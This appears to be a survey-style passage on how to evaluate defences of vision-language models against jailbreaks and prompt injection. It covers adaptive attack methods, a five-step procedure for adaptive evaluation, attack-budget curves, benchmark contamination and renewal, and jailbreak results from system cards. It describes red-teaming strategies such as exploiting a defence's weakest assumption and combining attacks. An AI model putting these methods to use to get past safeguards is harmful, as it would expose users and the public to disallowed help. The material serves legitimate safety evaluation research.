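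*IDEATOR* (2024) presents another automated attack, in which one VLM writes test inputs for another. It includes a preliminary retest of AdaShield, the protective prompt from the second set of results in the original paradox. On LLaVA, AdaShield reduced the ASR of FigStep from 44% to 6% and that of the MM-SafetyBench attack from 46% to 5%, but it reduced the new attack's ASR only from 82% to 73%. The 82% comes from inputs developed against a different model, MiniGPT-4, so the attack had probably not adapted to AdaShield. An attack that had might succeed more often.

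*IDEATOR* also uses its attack method to build VLJailbreakBench, a benchmark of 3,654 items based on 916 harmful requests, and tests 11 models on it. The base set has one item per request, written by a weak VLM and selected because it worked against LLaVA-1.5. The challenge set has up to three items per request, written by stronger models and selected because they worked against GPT-4o Mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest attack success rate of the 11 models on both sets, with 1.09% on the base set and 19.65% on the challenge set. GPT-4o's rate was 8.52% on the base set and 46.31% on the challenge set.

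The ranking of models changed as well. Gemini 2.0 Flash was by far the least safe model on the base set, at 53.38%, compared with 20.63% for its reasoning version, Flash Thinking. On the challenge set, Flash Thinking did slightly worse, with 71.44% against 66.84%. (Flash Thinking also helped to write the challenge items and judged every response, including its own.)

VLJailbreakBench, however, is also a fixed list. An adaptive search against one or two models produced its items, so for every other model they are attacks prepared in advance. Every challenge item had worked against GPT-4o Mini, the original target, during construction, yet the model's ASR in the final test was only 72.21%. Random sampling, an update to the model or a change of judge could each explain the drop.

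Attacks also achieve high success rates against VLMs with several defences. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall success rate of 58.5% against such models.

### How to carry out an adaptive evaluation

The experience from these retests suggests a procedure with five steps.

1. **State the threat model.** For a VLM, it should also say whether attackers can supply their own images or continue a conversation over several turns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: to the model's internals, to its outputs with their probabilities, and to the final text only. The test should stay within the limits under which the defence claims to work, as it did in the 2018 retests. Exceeding those limits may reveal a danger, but it doesn't refute the claim.

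2. **Give the evaluator full knowledge of the defence.** This includes the code and any hidden instructions. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design, because a secret that protects a product used by many people may not stay secret. The assumption makes a measurable difference. With Llama 3.3 70B, the ASR against MELON was 76% when the attacking model knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it had a full description.

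3. **Aim at the weakest assumption.** Every defence relies on some regularity in the attacks. A detector that reads only the user's text assumes that the text reveals the danger, and fine-tuning on VLGuard assumes that later harmful requests resemble those in the training data. The evaluator should write such assumptions down and test inputs that violate them. The rewording experiment in *Safety Mirage* did this by finding the words that a fine-tuned model relied on and then changing them.

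4. **Raise the budget until success levels off.** The automated search in the AgentDojo tests usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. But a plateau may only mean that one method has run out of ideas. People succeeded on scenarios where the search had failed after 800 attempts, so the evaluator should try a different method before concluding that the defence has held.

5. **Confirm the successes independently.** An attack that works towards a high score from a judge can learn to satisfy the judge without getting any harmful help. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen in one of their tests, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. The final verdict should come from people, or at least from a judge that took no part in the search.

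The choice of judge can considerably change the result of an adaptive attack. When ARMS attacked GPT-4o with requests that violate the EU AI Act, its ASR was 76.9% with GPT-4o as the judge and 100% with o3-mini. Chen and colleagues suggest that o3-mini guided the attack better, but it may also have scored the results more leniently. Because each judge both guided the search and scored the results, separating the two explanations would require a third judge.

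### Reporting success against budget

A single ASR from an adaptive test is hard to interpret, because it depends on how long the evaluator kept trying. It is better to record the attempt tᵢ at which the first attack on request i succeeded, and to report the whole curve:

ASR(N) = share of requests with tᵢ ≤ N.

The results in *IDEATOR* give such a curve for 100 harmful requests to MiniGPT-4, where humans reviewed the responses. The table shows five points on the curve.

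| Attempts allowed per request | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 3 | 64 |
| 7 | 85 |
| 14 | 92 |
| 21 | 94 |

An evaluator who stopped after one attempt would have reported less than half the final rate. Between 14 and 21 attempts, the attack succeeded on only two more requests, so this method was close to its limit. Some requests were also much harder than others. If every attempt had an independent 45% chance of success, seven attempts would have succeeded on more than 98% of the requests instead of the observed 85%.

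Summaries of the curve can mislead. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of attempts before the first success, counting only the tasks on which the search succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, this median is 73.5. But the search succeeded on only 47% of the tasks, so the median over all tasks is more than 800. A defence that stops most attacks completely but fails quickly on the rest would look weak by the median over successful tasks, and strong by the median over all tasks.

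A defence can greatly reduce the success rate per attempt without stopping every attack. In one contest challenge, with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. For the version without reasoning, the rate with MELON is 0.0%. If participants beat every challenge, as claimed, rounding must hide a rare success.

### Combining several attacks

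When an evaluation includes several attacks, the most useful figure is the share of requests on which any of them succeeds, since an attacker can try them all. Papers usually print one ASR per attack, and these only set limits on the combined rate:

highest single ASR ≤ combined ASR ≤ sum of the ASRs (at most 100%).

Suppose three attacks have ASRs of 4%, 5% and 6% on the same 500 requests, which means 20, 25 and 30 successes. If the 30 requests include all the others, the combined rate is 6%. If no request appears twice, at least one attack succeeds on 75 requests and the rate is 15%. If the attacks succeed independently of each other, the rate is

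1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.94 = 14.3%.

The three ASRs average 5%, which is lower than the smallest possible combined rate, so the average shouldn't be used to summarise the risk.

Chen and colleagues ran every strategy available to ARMS on each StrongREJECT request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept the highest judge score. The best single strategy averaged 49.4%, while the best result for each request averaged 84.0%. If the strategies failed independently, the ten best alone would reach about 87%, so they seem to have failed on largely different requests. The adaptive agent, which could also combine and revise strategies, reached 95.2%. Even a complete table of fixed attacks would therefore have missed some of the vulnerability.

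To calculate the combined rate, readers need the result for each request under each attack. Publishing these results as yes-or-no verdicts, without the successful inputs, would be enough and would not help attackers much.

### Cost, skill and comparability

Adaptive tests take more resources than running a fixed list, and small research groups may not be able to hold a contest with prizes. They can start with a fixed list and need an adaptive test only if the defence passes. Even a modest search can then be informative. The attack on MiniGPT-4 needed 5.34 queries on average and ran on a single A100 GPU. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to publish it in a form that makes it easy for others to try.

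A related complaint is that attackers with unlimited attempts are unrealistic. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before a success rose from 13 without a defence to 46 with PIGuard. That could matter for a product that suspends users after repeated violations, but PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues chose to study whether a defence can be broken rather than how much effort it takes, though they accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers. A budget curve covers both questions, and a developer can use it to find the attack success rate at the number of attempts the product would allow.

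The dependence on the attacker's skill is more troubling. ARMS reached an ASR of 95.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GPT-4o running the attack, but 80.6% with Qwen3-235B. A low adaptive ASR may therefore reflect a weak evaluator. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their retests that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence. Later automated attacks have broken enough defences to make that conclusion look too strong, but they still miss cases that people find. Evaluators can't remove this dependence, but they can report who carried out the attacks, how long they worked and what they tried, and ask a second team to repeat the test.

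Results from adaptive attacks are also hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defences by their figures, since the benchmarks and attacks differed. In their contest, for example, a higher share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it for five of six models. The two groups of submissions probably differed in skill or effort, since it is hard to see how the detector could have helped the attackers.

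Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same problem and offer a fixed benchmark of 1,020 items from their attacks for comparing models. This is a sensible use of a fixed list, as long as nobody treats a low score as proof of safety. Another option is to use the same attacking model, budget and judge for every defence but let the attacks differ. This compares how defences fare against one particular attacker, which is closer to what most users of the results want to know.

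### Unbroken defences and certified robustness

Failing to break a defence doesn't prove that it is safe, however good the evaluator is. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Their 2018 paper listed five warning signs that a defence only hides information from the attack algorithm, and later researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case.

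Certified robustness avoids the search by using a mathematical proof. For a classifier f and an input x, a certificate states that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε.

For images, the distance might be the largest change to any pixel, and ε might be 8/256 of the brightness range, a common limit in this research. If a detector blocks a picture and has a certificate for it, no attacker can get a copy past the detector by changing each pixel by at most 8/256. This guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which empirical tests cannot rule out.

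But the guarantee holds only within the distance ε, so it doesn't cover an attacker who draws a new picture or writes the request out as text. FigStep's images, for example, are not slightly altered versions of anything the detector has seen. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (the 2021 survey) notes that people sometimes assume certified defences are safe from adaptive attacks, and cites the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues as a counterexample. If the proof and the program are both correct, such an attack must work outside the proof's conditions.

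A certificate also guarantees only that the detector will give slightly altered copies of a picture the same answer as the original, not that the answer is right. If the detector wrongly passes the original, it will pass all the copies too. No proof can yet cover "harmful help" in general, because nobody has a mathematical definition of it.

Some defences are designed to resist prompt injection by making an AI agent fix its plan before it reads any outside material. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their study because prompt injection could not succeed against them in most of the study's scenarios. However, such an agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. The design also doesn't address jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user and would be part of the plan from the start.

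## Unseen, private and regularly renewed test sets

Not every research group can run a good adaptive attack. An easier check is to score a defence on items its designers have never seen. A public benchmark score can overstate how well a defence works for several reasons, so what a good result on new items shows depends on how they differ from the public ones.

One problem is contamination, where the model's training data included the test items or close copies of them. FigStep, VLSafe, VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench are all public, so a model trained on recent web data may have seen them. New items made by the same method expose this. If they are as difficult as the old ones, a model should do about equally well on both unless it memorised the old items, in which case it will do worse on the new ones.

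Designers can tune a defence to a benchmark without copying its items, by training on the same kind of item or building the defence around it. The defence then scores just as well on new items of that kind, so the evaluator has to change the kind of item to expose the tuning. A new harm category tests whether refusals extend beyond the topics in the training data. A new image style, such as photographs instead of pictures of text, tests whether the defence depends on how the images look. New attack families matter most for a defence like AdaShield, whose designers had one type of attack in mind. It is best to change one of these at a time, because a drop in score on a set that differs in every way has no clear cause.

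Repeated selection occurs when designers try many versions of a defence on a public test and publish the best result. Suppose 20 versions all have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 2%, and each is tested on 500 items. If chance affects each version independently, there is a 74% probability that at least one scores 1.0% or lower, which is at most half the true rate, through luck alone. Scoring each defence only once on new items exposes this, even if the new items are of the same kind as the old ones. A private test set that returns a score after every submission has the same weakness as a public one.

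### Do defences carry over to unseen datasets?

Guo and colleagues conclude that defences carry over well to jailbreak datasets their designers did not use. For example, fine-tuning on VLGuard reduced LLaVA-1.5's ASR on FigStep to zero, although the training data contained no FigStep items.

The datasets are more similar than their names suggest. Guo and colleagues list VLGuard as containing pictures of written text, like FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and harmful text with safe images, like VLSafe. Fine-tuning a model on VLGuard therefore trains it on examples close to those in each of the other three.

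VLSBench is a harder test of transfer. The LLaVA-1.5-7B model fine-tuned on VLGuard still failed on almost four in five VLSBench items, so blanket refusal can't explain its good scores on FigStep's questions and VLSafe. It seems to have learned to react to the explicit signs of danger in those older datasets. The model's ability also matters, since Qwen2-VL-7B did far better on VLSBench with the same training data.

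Transfer also depends on whether the harm category or the attack family changes. When Zong and colleagues tested a model trained without privacy examples, refusals still carried over to that category. Transfer across attack families is worse. The simple version of AdaShield stopped nearly all FigStep attacks on GPT-4o but far fewer MML attacks. These results cover only a few models and defences, but they suggest that shared construction explains much of the transfer that Guo and colleagues report. A cleaner experiment would present one set of harmful requests in several image styles and attack families, and test a defence completed before the items existed.

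### A benchmark built in a week

Making new items by hand takes months. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, present VLSafetyBencher, a system that builds a safety benchmark for VLMs without human help. It works in four stages, each run by an AI agent:

1. The system filters a pool of about 300,000 images, removes duplicates and sorts the rest into 20 kinds of harm.
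2. It generates a question for each image. In some items only the image or only the text is harmful, in others the danger comes from the combination, and in a third group the text contradicts the image.
3. It rewords the questions, adds simple jailbreaks, and crops, blurs or otherwise alters the images.
4. It selects up to 4,000 items that provoke harmful responses, cover a wide range of subjects and separate the models.

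To measure how well an item separates models, Zhu and colleagues run it on a random set of VLMs. If a share p of the responses is harmful, the item's separability is

C = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Separability is 1 when half of the responses are harmful, about 0.47 when a tenth are, and 0 when all are harmful or all are harmless. It makes up 50% of an item's total score, harmfulness 30% and diversity 20%.

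The table compares the result with two existing benchmarks, SafeBench and MLLMGuard, and with a version of VLSafetyBencher that skips the last stage.

| Benchmark | Mean ASR across models (%) | Gap between highest and lowest ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 22.81 | 54.30 |
| MLLMGuard | 34.32 | 46.38 |
| VLSafetyBencher | 39.16 | 69.97 |
| VLSafetyBencher without selection | 20.76 | 40.37 |

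The 70-point gap comes partly from choosing items on which models disagree. Without that step, the generated items separate the models less well than either older benchmark. Choosing such items is a sensible way to rank models, but the resulting gap is a poor measure of how much the models would differ in ordinary use. Some disagreement in a small trial is also due to chance, so it would be better to select items with one group of models and rank a different group.

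The gap also depends on the weakest model. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, has a safety rate of 27.81%, and Claude Sonnet 4 has 97.78%. Leaving out InstructBLIP would shrink the gap among the 20 models in the main results from about 70 points to about 55. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 score 93.78% and 92.87%, so the benchmark started out close to saturation for the strongest commercial models.

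People checked 150 items and found that 140 combined text and image as intended. This check doesn't show that the requests are harmful or that the judges' verdicts are right. All three judges are automated, and one is the vision version of Llama Guard 3, which missed about half of the unsafe responses in an earlier test with combined dangers.

The build took 7.57 days and cost $1.34 in fees for a commercial language model, not counting the use of 16 A800 GPUs. The pool includes 134,000 images from existing safety datasets, so a model may have seen those images in training, although not with these questions.

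### New variants of old items

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to vary the items of an existing benchmark. *SDEval* (2025) does this for VLSBench and MLLMGuard. The table shows safety rates on the original and altered versions of VLSBench, where both refusals and warnings count as safe.

| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.39 | 55.09 | 4.30 |
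| GPT-4o | 58.50 | 52.83 | 5.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.34 | 44.27 | 3.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.15 | 29.94 | 8.21 |

The original figure for GPT-4o may be wrong. Its refusal and warning rates, 53.01% and 10.22%, add up to 63.23%, which differs from the reported total, whereas the other totals in the table equal the sum of their rates. If the two rates are right, GPT-4o's drop is more than ten points.

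Every model did worse on the altered items, but this doesn't prove contamination, because the changes may have made the items harder. A model whose training ended before VLSBench came out in November 2024 could serve as a control. If its score dropped as much as the others', contamination would be an unlikely cause. Claude Sonnet 4 refused outright more often on the altered items (18.83%, up from 11.83%), but its total still fell because its warnings dropped from 35.52% to 25.44%.

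The ranking of the four models stayed the same, and the drops are small compared with other differences between tests. Hu and colleagues measured a safety rate of 21.43% for GPT-4o on VLSBench in 2024, while *SDEval* reports 58.50% for the same model on the original items. The model may have changed, or the judges may have differed. Either way, anyone who compared the 2024 score with the score on the altered version would see a large improvement where *SDEval* found a decline. An evaluator should therefore always run the old and new items together.

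Varying old items may not separate models much better either. When Zhu and colleagues applied the dynamic method DME to MLLMGuard, the gap between the highest and lowest attack success rates grew only from 46.38 to 47.80 points.

### Hidden prompts and hidden attacks

MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, keeps part of its tests secret. Its AILuminate safety benchmark for text models has a practice set for developers and a hidden official set. In October 2025 it added a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe. The benchmark measures each model on ordinary harmful prompts, transforms the prompts with jailbreak attacks, and measures it again. The main result is the resilience gap:

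resilience gap = safety rate on ordinary prompts − safety rate under attack.

| | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39 | 5 |
| Ordinary prompts | 1,200 | 400 |
| Safety rate, ordinary prompts (%) | 79.89 | 83.25 |
| Safety rate, under attack (%) | 60.07 | 57.98 |
| Resilience gap (points) | 19.81 | 25.27 |

The image part uses the English prompts from MSTS, the test suite with the banknote example, and only two attacks. One succeeded every time against one model and never against another. The other lowered the safety rate of all five models by 3 to 20 points. Because the results are so uneven, the average of 25.27 points could change a lot if MLCommons added a third attack or a sixth model. Results were also uneven in the text part, where nearly every attack lowered at least one model's safety rate by more than 30 points, but some attacks hardly affected other models.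 A test of transfer to new attacks therefore needs several attack families.

Version 0.5 is only partly unseen, because the ordinary prompts are public in both the text and image parts. MLCommons doesn't disclose the attacks, but Goel and colleagues describe them as publicly known, so a developer may already have trained a model against them. They promise hidden prompts for version 1.0, which they planned for the first quarter of 2026. MLCommons lists the jailbreak benchmark as a version 0.5 draft on its overview page and plans to bring the image part up to the level of the text part.

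The judge is the weakest part of the text results. On a human-labelled sample of attacked prompts, it missed 17.1% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. Under attack, it flagged about 39.9% of all responses. Correcting for both error rates gives

(0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) = 0.19,

so the true share of harmful responses may have been closer to 19%. The same correction fails for the ordinary prompts, because the judge flagged only 20.1% of those responses, fewer than its false alarms alone should produce. It must raise fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts than on attacked ones, and some of the resilience gap may come from that difference. Goel and colleagues accept that the judge isn't accurate enough for a final version.

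In the image part, the judge reads a human-written description of the picture and makes fewer mistakes. It misses 5.5% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 9.0% of the harmless ones. These rates are for ordinary prompts, and the judge may do worse under attack.

Reports of a resilience gap also need to include both safety rates. A model that drops from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one that drops from 98% to 88%, but it is less safe in both conditions. A program that refuses everything has no gap. Goel and colleagues report both rates and say that their grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Their top grade requires at most 0.1% unsafe responses, which 400 image prompts can't verify. Even if none of the 400 responses were unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate would be about 0.75%.

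### MME-Safety and the predicted cycle

Guo and colleagues predicted that researchers would keep collecting new benchmarks and that a full defence would follow each one. MME-Safety, which Shi and colleagues published in September 2026, is one of the latest attempts at a harder benchmark. It has 3,801 items in nine risk categories and sorts text and images into three levels by how well they hide the harmful intent. Images at the lowest level contain writing that states the intent, those at the middle level show dangerous things without explaining them, and those at the highest level look neutral. The nine combinations of text and image levels are about equally common, so an evaluator can see where a model's defences fail.

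Among the 17 models tested, the share of harmful responses ranged from 11.31% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 55.62% for DeepSeek-VL2. The share was 11.87% for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and 34.42% for Gemini 3 Pro.

But Shi and colleagues tested the models without any added defence, so their results don't show whether the methods that solved FigStep would also solve MME-Safety. The benchmark also seems to contain only harmful requests, so it can't be used to measure over-refusal. With the most innocent text, the share of responses that addressed the request fell from 93% to 50.8% as the images became more neutral. Models may therefore misunderstand some of the hardest items, and a response based on a misunderstanding can count as safe.

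MME-Safety is not completely unseen either. Shi and colleagues started from two public benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench and SIUO, and kept the pairs that clearly conveyed a danger. These included 430 of MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 questions. (This supports the suspicion that many of its generated pictures never conveyed the request, although some questions may have dropped out for other reasons.) With three wordings and two kinds of image each, 430 requests would make 2,580 items. That is close to the number of MME-Safety items at the two lower image levels, so up to two thirds of the benchmark may come from requests that have been public since 2023. GPT-4o helped to write the rest, and four annotators checked every item.

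Benchmarks have so far saturated at different speeds. FigStep appeared in 2023, and fine-tuning on VLGuard reduced its ASR to zero the following year. VLSBench has lasted longer, and the best safety rate on it in *SDEval*'s table is only 59.39%. Replacing saturated benchmarks is worthwhile if each new one leads developers to fix a real kind of failure, but not if they only learn to recognise the new items.

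To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can test existing defences on a new benchmark before the designers of those defences have seen it. If the defences that did well on the last benchmark also do better than undefended models on this one, some of the progress was general. Later scores are less informative, because the designers have had time to adapt. Building benchmarks faster doesn't help much. VLSafetyBencher takes a week to build one, while fine-tuning a 7B model on VLGuard took less than an hour, so a developer with a suitable training set can adapt to the new items soon after they are public.

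### The price of secrecy

Keeping the test items private keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. Chouldechova and colleagues found the dating-app question among supposedly harmful requests because they could read the list, and Shi and colleagues could remove weak MM-SafetyBench items for the same reason. A private set may contain just as many mistakes without its users knowing.

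Users also have to trust the host. Goel and colleagues include employees of Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, companies with a commercial interest in how models score. Nothing suggests that they favoured anyone, and the draft covers only models with downloadable weights. But MLCommons published the results without naming the models, so outsiders can't reproduce a particular score. Withholding working attacks makes sense because they might help people misuse a product, but that reason applies less strongly to the list of models or to the share of each model's responses that a human checked.

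A test set can also lose its secrecy when it is used. To test a commercial model, the host usually has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, which may log them. An agreement not to store the prompts helps only if the developer keeps to it.

Independent auditors could read a random sample of hidden items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share that is faulty. If they found no fault in 100 items, the 95% upper bound on the faulty share of the whole test would be about 3%. The host can also publish a cryptographic hash of the item list before testing, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. When the host retires items, it can release them so that outsiders can check both the hash and the quality of the old test. Delayed release doesn't protect anyone who relied on a faulty score in the meantime, but it gives the host a reason to write items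 carefully.

### Comparing scores across versions

Renewing a test set makes its scores hard to compare over time. Zhu and colleagues replaced the worst half of SafeBench's items, and the mean attack success rate on the same models rose from 22.81% to 31.76%. Someone comparing only the scores from different years might conclude that models had become less safe.

Running the old models on the new version solves the problem if those models are still available. Open models remain available, but companies withdraw commercial ones. For withdrawn models, a benchmark needs anchor items, which appear unchanged in both versions. Suppose each version has 500 items, 100 of them anchors. Model X was tested on version 1 and is no longer available, and model Y was tested on version 2.

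| | ASR on 100 anchors (%) | ASR on the other 400 items (%) | ASR on the whole version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, version 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model Y, version 2 | 12 | 27 | 24 |

Y looks less safe than X by total score but is safer on the items that both models took. To estimate how X would have done on version 2, one can convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and assume the new items are harder to handle safely by the same amount for every model.

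For Y, the log-odds are −1.99 on the anchors and −0.99 on the new items, a difference of 1.00. X has −1.39 on the anchors, so its estimate for the new items is −0.39, or an ASR of about 40%. Its total on version 2 would be

(100 × 20% + 400 × 40%) / 500 = 36%.

The linked comparison is therefore 36% for X and 24% for Y.

With only 100 anchors, though, this conclusion is weak. The 8-point difference on the anchors has a standard error of about 5 points if the two results are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. With 500 anchors, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. The assumption about difficulty may also be wrong, for example if the new items use photographs that one model can't interpret. Running a few open models on both versions would show whether the shift in difficulty is similar for all of them.

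*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a more elaborate form of this method to compare the abilities of models from successive half-years. It fits a statistical model in which each item has a difficulty that stays fixed from one period to the next. The paper's main experiment tests a way to postpone renewing the test set. A language model compared how different systems had solved items that they all got right, and used this to predict their results on harder items. The average squared error was about a fifth of the error when predicting from the saturated scores alone. However, the predictions underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, and the experiment covers tasks such as mathematics and coding. The approach may not help with jailbreak benchmarks, because a short refusal contains far less information than a worked solution.

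Anchors can saturate or leak like any other item. If both X and Y had an ASR of zero on them, the log-odds would be undefined and the anchors could not serve as a link, so good defences must still fail on some of them. If the anchors leak into training data, newer models will do too well on them. The new items will then seem harder than they are, and the estimate for an older model will be too high. One warning sign is a model whose results on anchors and new items differ much more than other models' results do. A host can limit the damage by replacing, say, a third of the anchors in each version and publishing the ones it retires.

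## What developers and public institutes report about deployed systems

Companies that run models can look at real conversations, while academic researchers who write new test items have to guess what people will ask. The companies publish some of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers all the measures discussed so far, with tests of jailbreaks, needless refusals and harmful requests that include images.

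### An image test that was already near its limit

OpenAI tests image input with disallowed requests that combine text and pictures, and measures the share of responses classified as safe. It introduced this test with an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score fell in the hate category, but the drop was not statistically significant.

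There was probably little room to improve. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives second-hand figures for older models' safety rates on what appears to be the same test.

| Model | Hate | Extremism | Illicit content | Attack planning | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
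| o3 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

Of these 24 scores, 17 are 98% or higher. The main version of GPT-5 could gain at most 1.4 points in any category. If OpenAI still uses this test, it is useful mainly for catching regressions.

OpenAI's description of the test doesn't mention a run without the images, so a model may score high by recognising danger from the text alone. The test's requests are also undisguised, and OpenAI's description of its jailbreak tests doesn't mention images. Neither kind of test seems to cover harmful requests disguised with the help of a picture, like those in FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. For these, readers still depend on academic results such as the 4.20% that Jia and colleagues measured for FigStep against GPT-5.

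### Harder tests drawn from real conversations

OpenAI has done more to renew its text tests. Its evaluations hub describes a standard set of disallowed requests and a harder "challenge" set created to measure further progress. An automatic grader checks whether each response is unsafe and whether the model refused a harmless request. The Astra card uses a newer set, the Production Benchmarks, because the standard tests had become "relatively saturated". Its conversations represent difficult examples from real use, and OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

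Scores on disallowed content now vary more, at least in some categories. In its August updates on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports scores as low as 60.4% for gore and several scores of 100% for hate.

Some categories may contain very few test items. The six extremism scores in that update take only three values, 90.6%, 92.5% and 94.3%, which match 48, 49 and 50 out of 53. The hate scores match 55, 56 and 57 out of 57. Multiples of these set sizes would also fit, but if the sets are this small, a model with a perfect hate score could still have a failure rate of up to 5.1%. OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the previous ChatGPT model except on gore and sexual content. This is weak evidence that the new model is as safe as the old one, because with 53 items even a drop from 50 safe responses to 44 would not be significant in a simple comparison.

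Building a test around existing models' failures makes those models look worse than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. It also advises against comparing scores across system cards, because the policies, graders and data change. Readers can therefore compare models within one card but can't track progress over several years of cards.

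Anthropic has also added harder tests, and a system card it published in February 2026 has a section of "experimental, higher-difficulty evaluations" alongside the standard ones. On the standard tests, Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.27% of harmful requests and Claude Mythos Preview to 97.84%, according to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of a later card. Almost all of the gap came from a category that Anthropic had just added, illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5% of the time.

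Mythos Preview also refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. It may simply have been more lenient.

### Jailbreak scores with intervals

OpenAI discloses more about jailbreaks than most academic papers do. Other AI models, instructed to get past GPT models, wrote the prompts. The table gives OpenAI's figures for the share of attacks each model refused without its production safeguards, with 95% confidence intervals.

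| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) | 73.8 (69.1–77.9) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) | 73.0 (68.3–77.2) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) | 77.0 (72.5–81.0) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) | 89.3 (85.7–92.0) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) | 87.5 (83.8–90.5) |

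Judging by the widths of the intervals, each category has a little under 400 prompts, enough to show that Astra resists these prompts far better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. But the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, and an attacker would write new ones for Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores are partly a result of how the prompts were selected.

OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half of the prompts in each category from an attacker model that it did not use to generate training data. But the table combines the two halves, so it doesn't show whether Astra fails more often on prompts from that attacker. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, and if all of those failures were on that attacker's prompts, its failure rate on them would be 17%.

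OpenAI also reports a test against held-out attackers that adapt over several turns. It plots the results against the number of attempts allowed, and counts the model as successful at n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n.

How safe GPT-5.6 Sol appears depends heavily on the test. It handled 94.3% of severe biology requests safely in an ordinary refusal test, but refused only 10.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks. The requests differ between the tests, so the gap doesn't measure the exact effect of the jailbreaks.

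The cycle of saturation that Guo and colleagues predicted also occurs within OpenAI. The company dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them, and it now uses automated tests that it introduced with GPT-5.6. One generation later, Astra scores 99.79% on one of these and 99.99% on another, which OpenAI already describes as saturated.

### Outside tests of refusals

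In OpenAI's own test on plain biology requests, Astra also handled 99.8% of severe requests safely. When SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra safeguards should raise the refusal rate, so SecureBio's figure is probably lower than OpenAI's because it used harder requests or different criteria for what should be refused.

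SecureBio measured both kinds of error and found that the share of harmless requests the system allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI's own biology test shows a smaller drop, from 98.9% to 97.8%. OpenAI describes Astra as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it handles harmful requests more safely and is also more helpful with legitimate ones, which may be true on average but isn't true of biology.

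OpenAI is more cautious about GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, and notes that some of its higher jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

### Measuring the effort an attack takes

A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI expects that some will exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them hard to find. Attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed list is a poor measure of that difficulty. Evaluators can instead record how many hours skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak, or how much computation a search needs.

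Unlike an attack success rate (ASR), the time testers need for a successful attack has no upper limit. But if they stop after 40 hours without success, the result is only "more than 40 hours". The time also depends on the testers' skill and access. An expert limited to text could need far longer than one who can also upload images.

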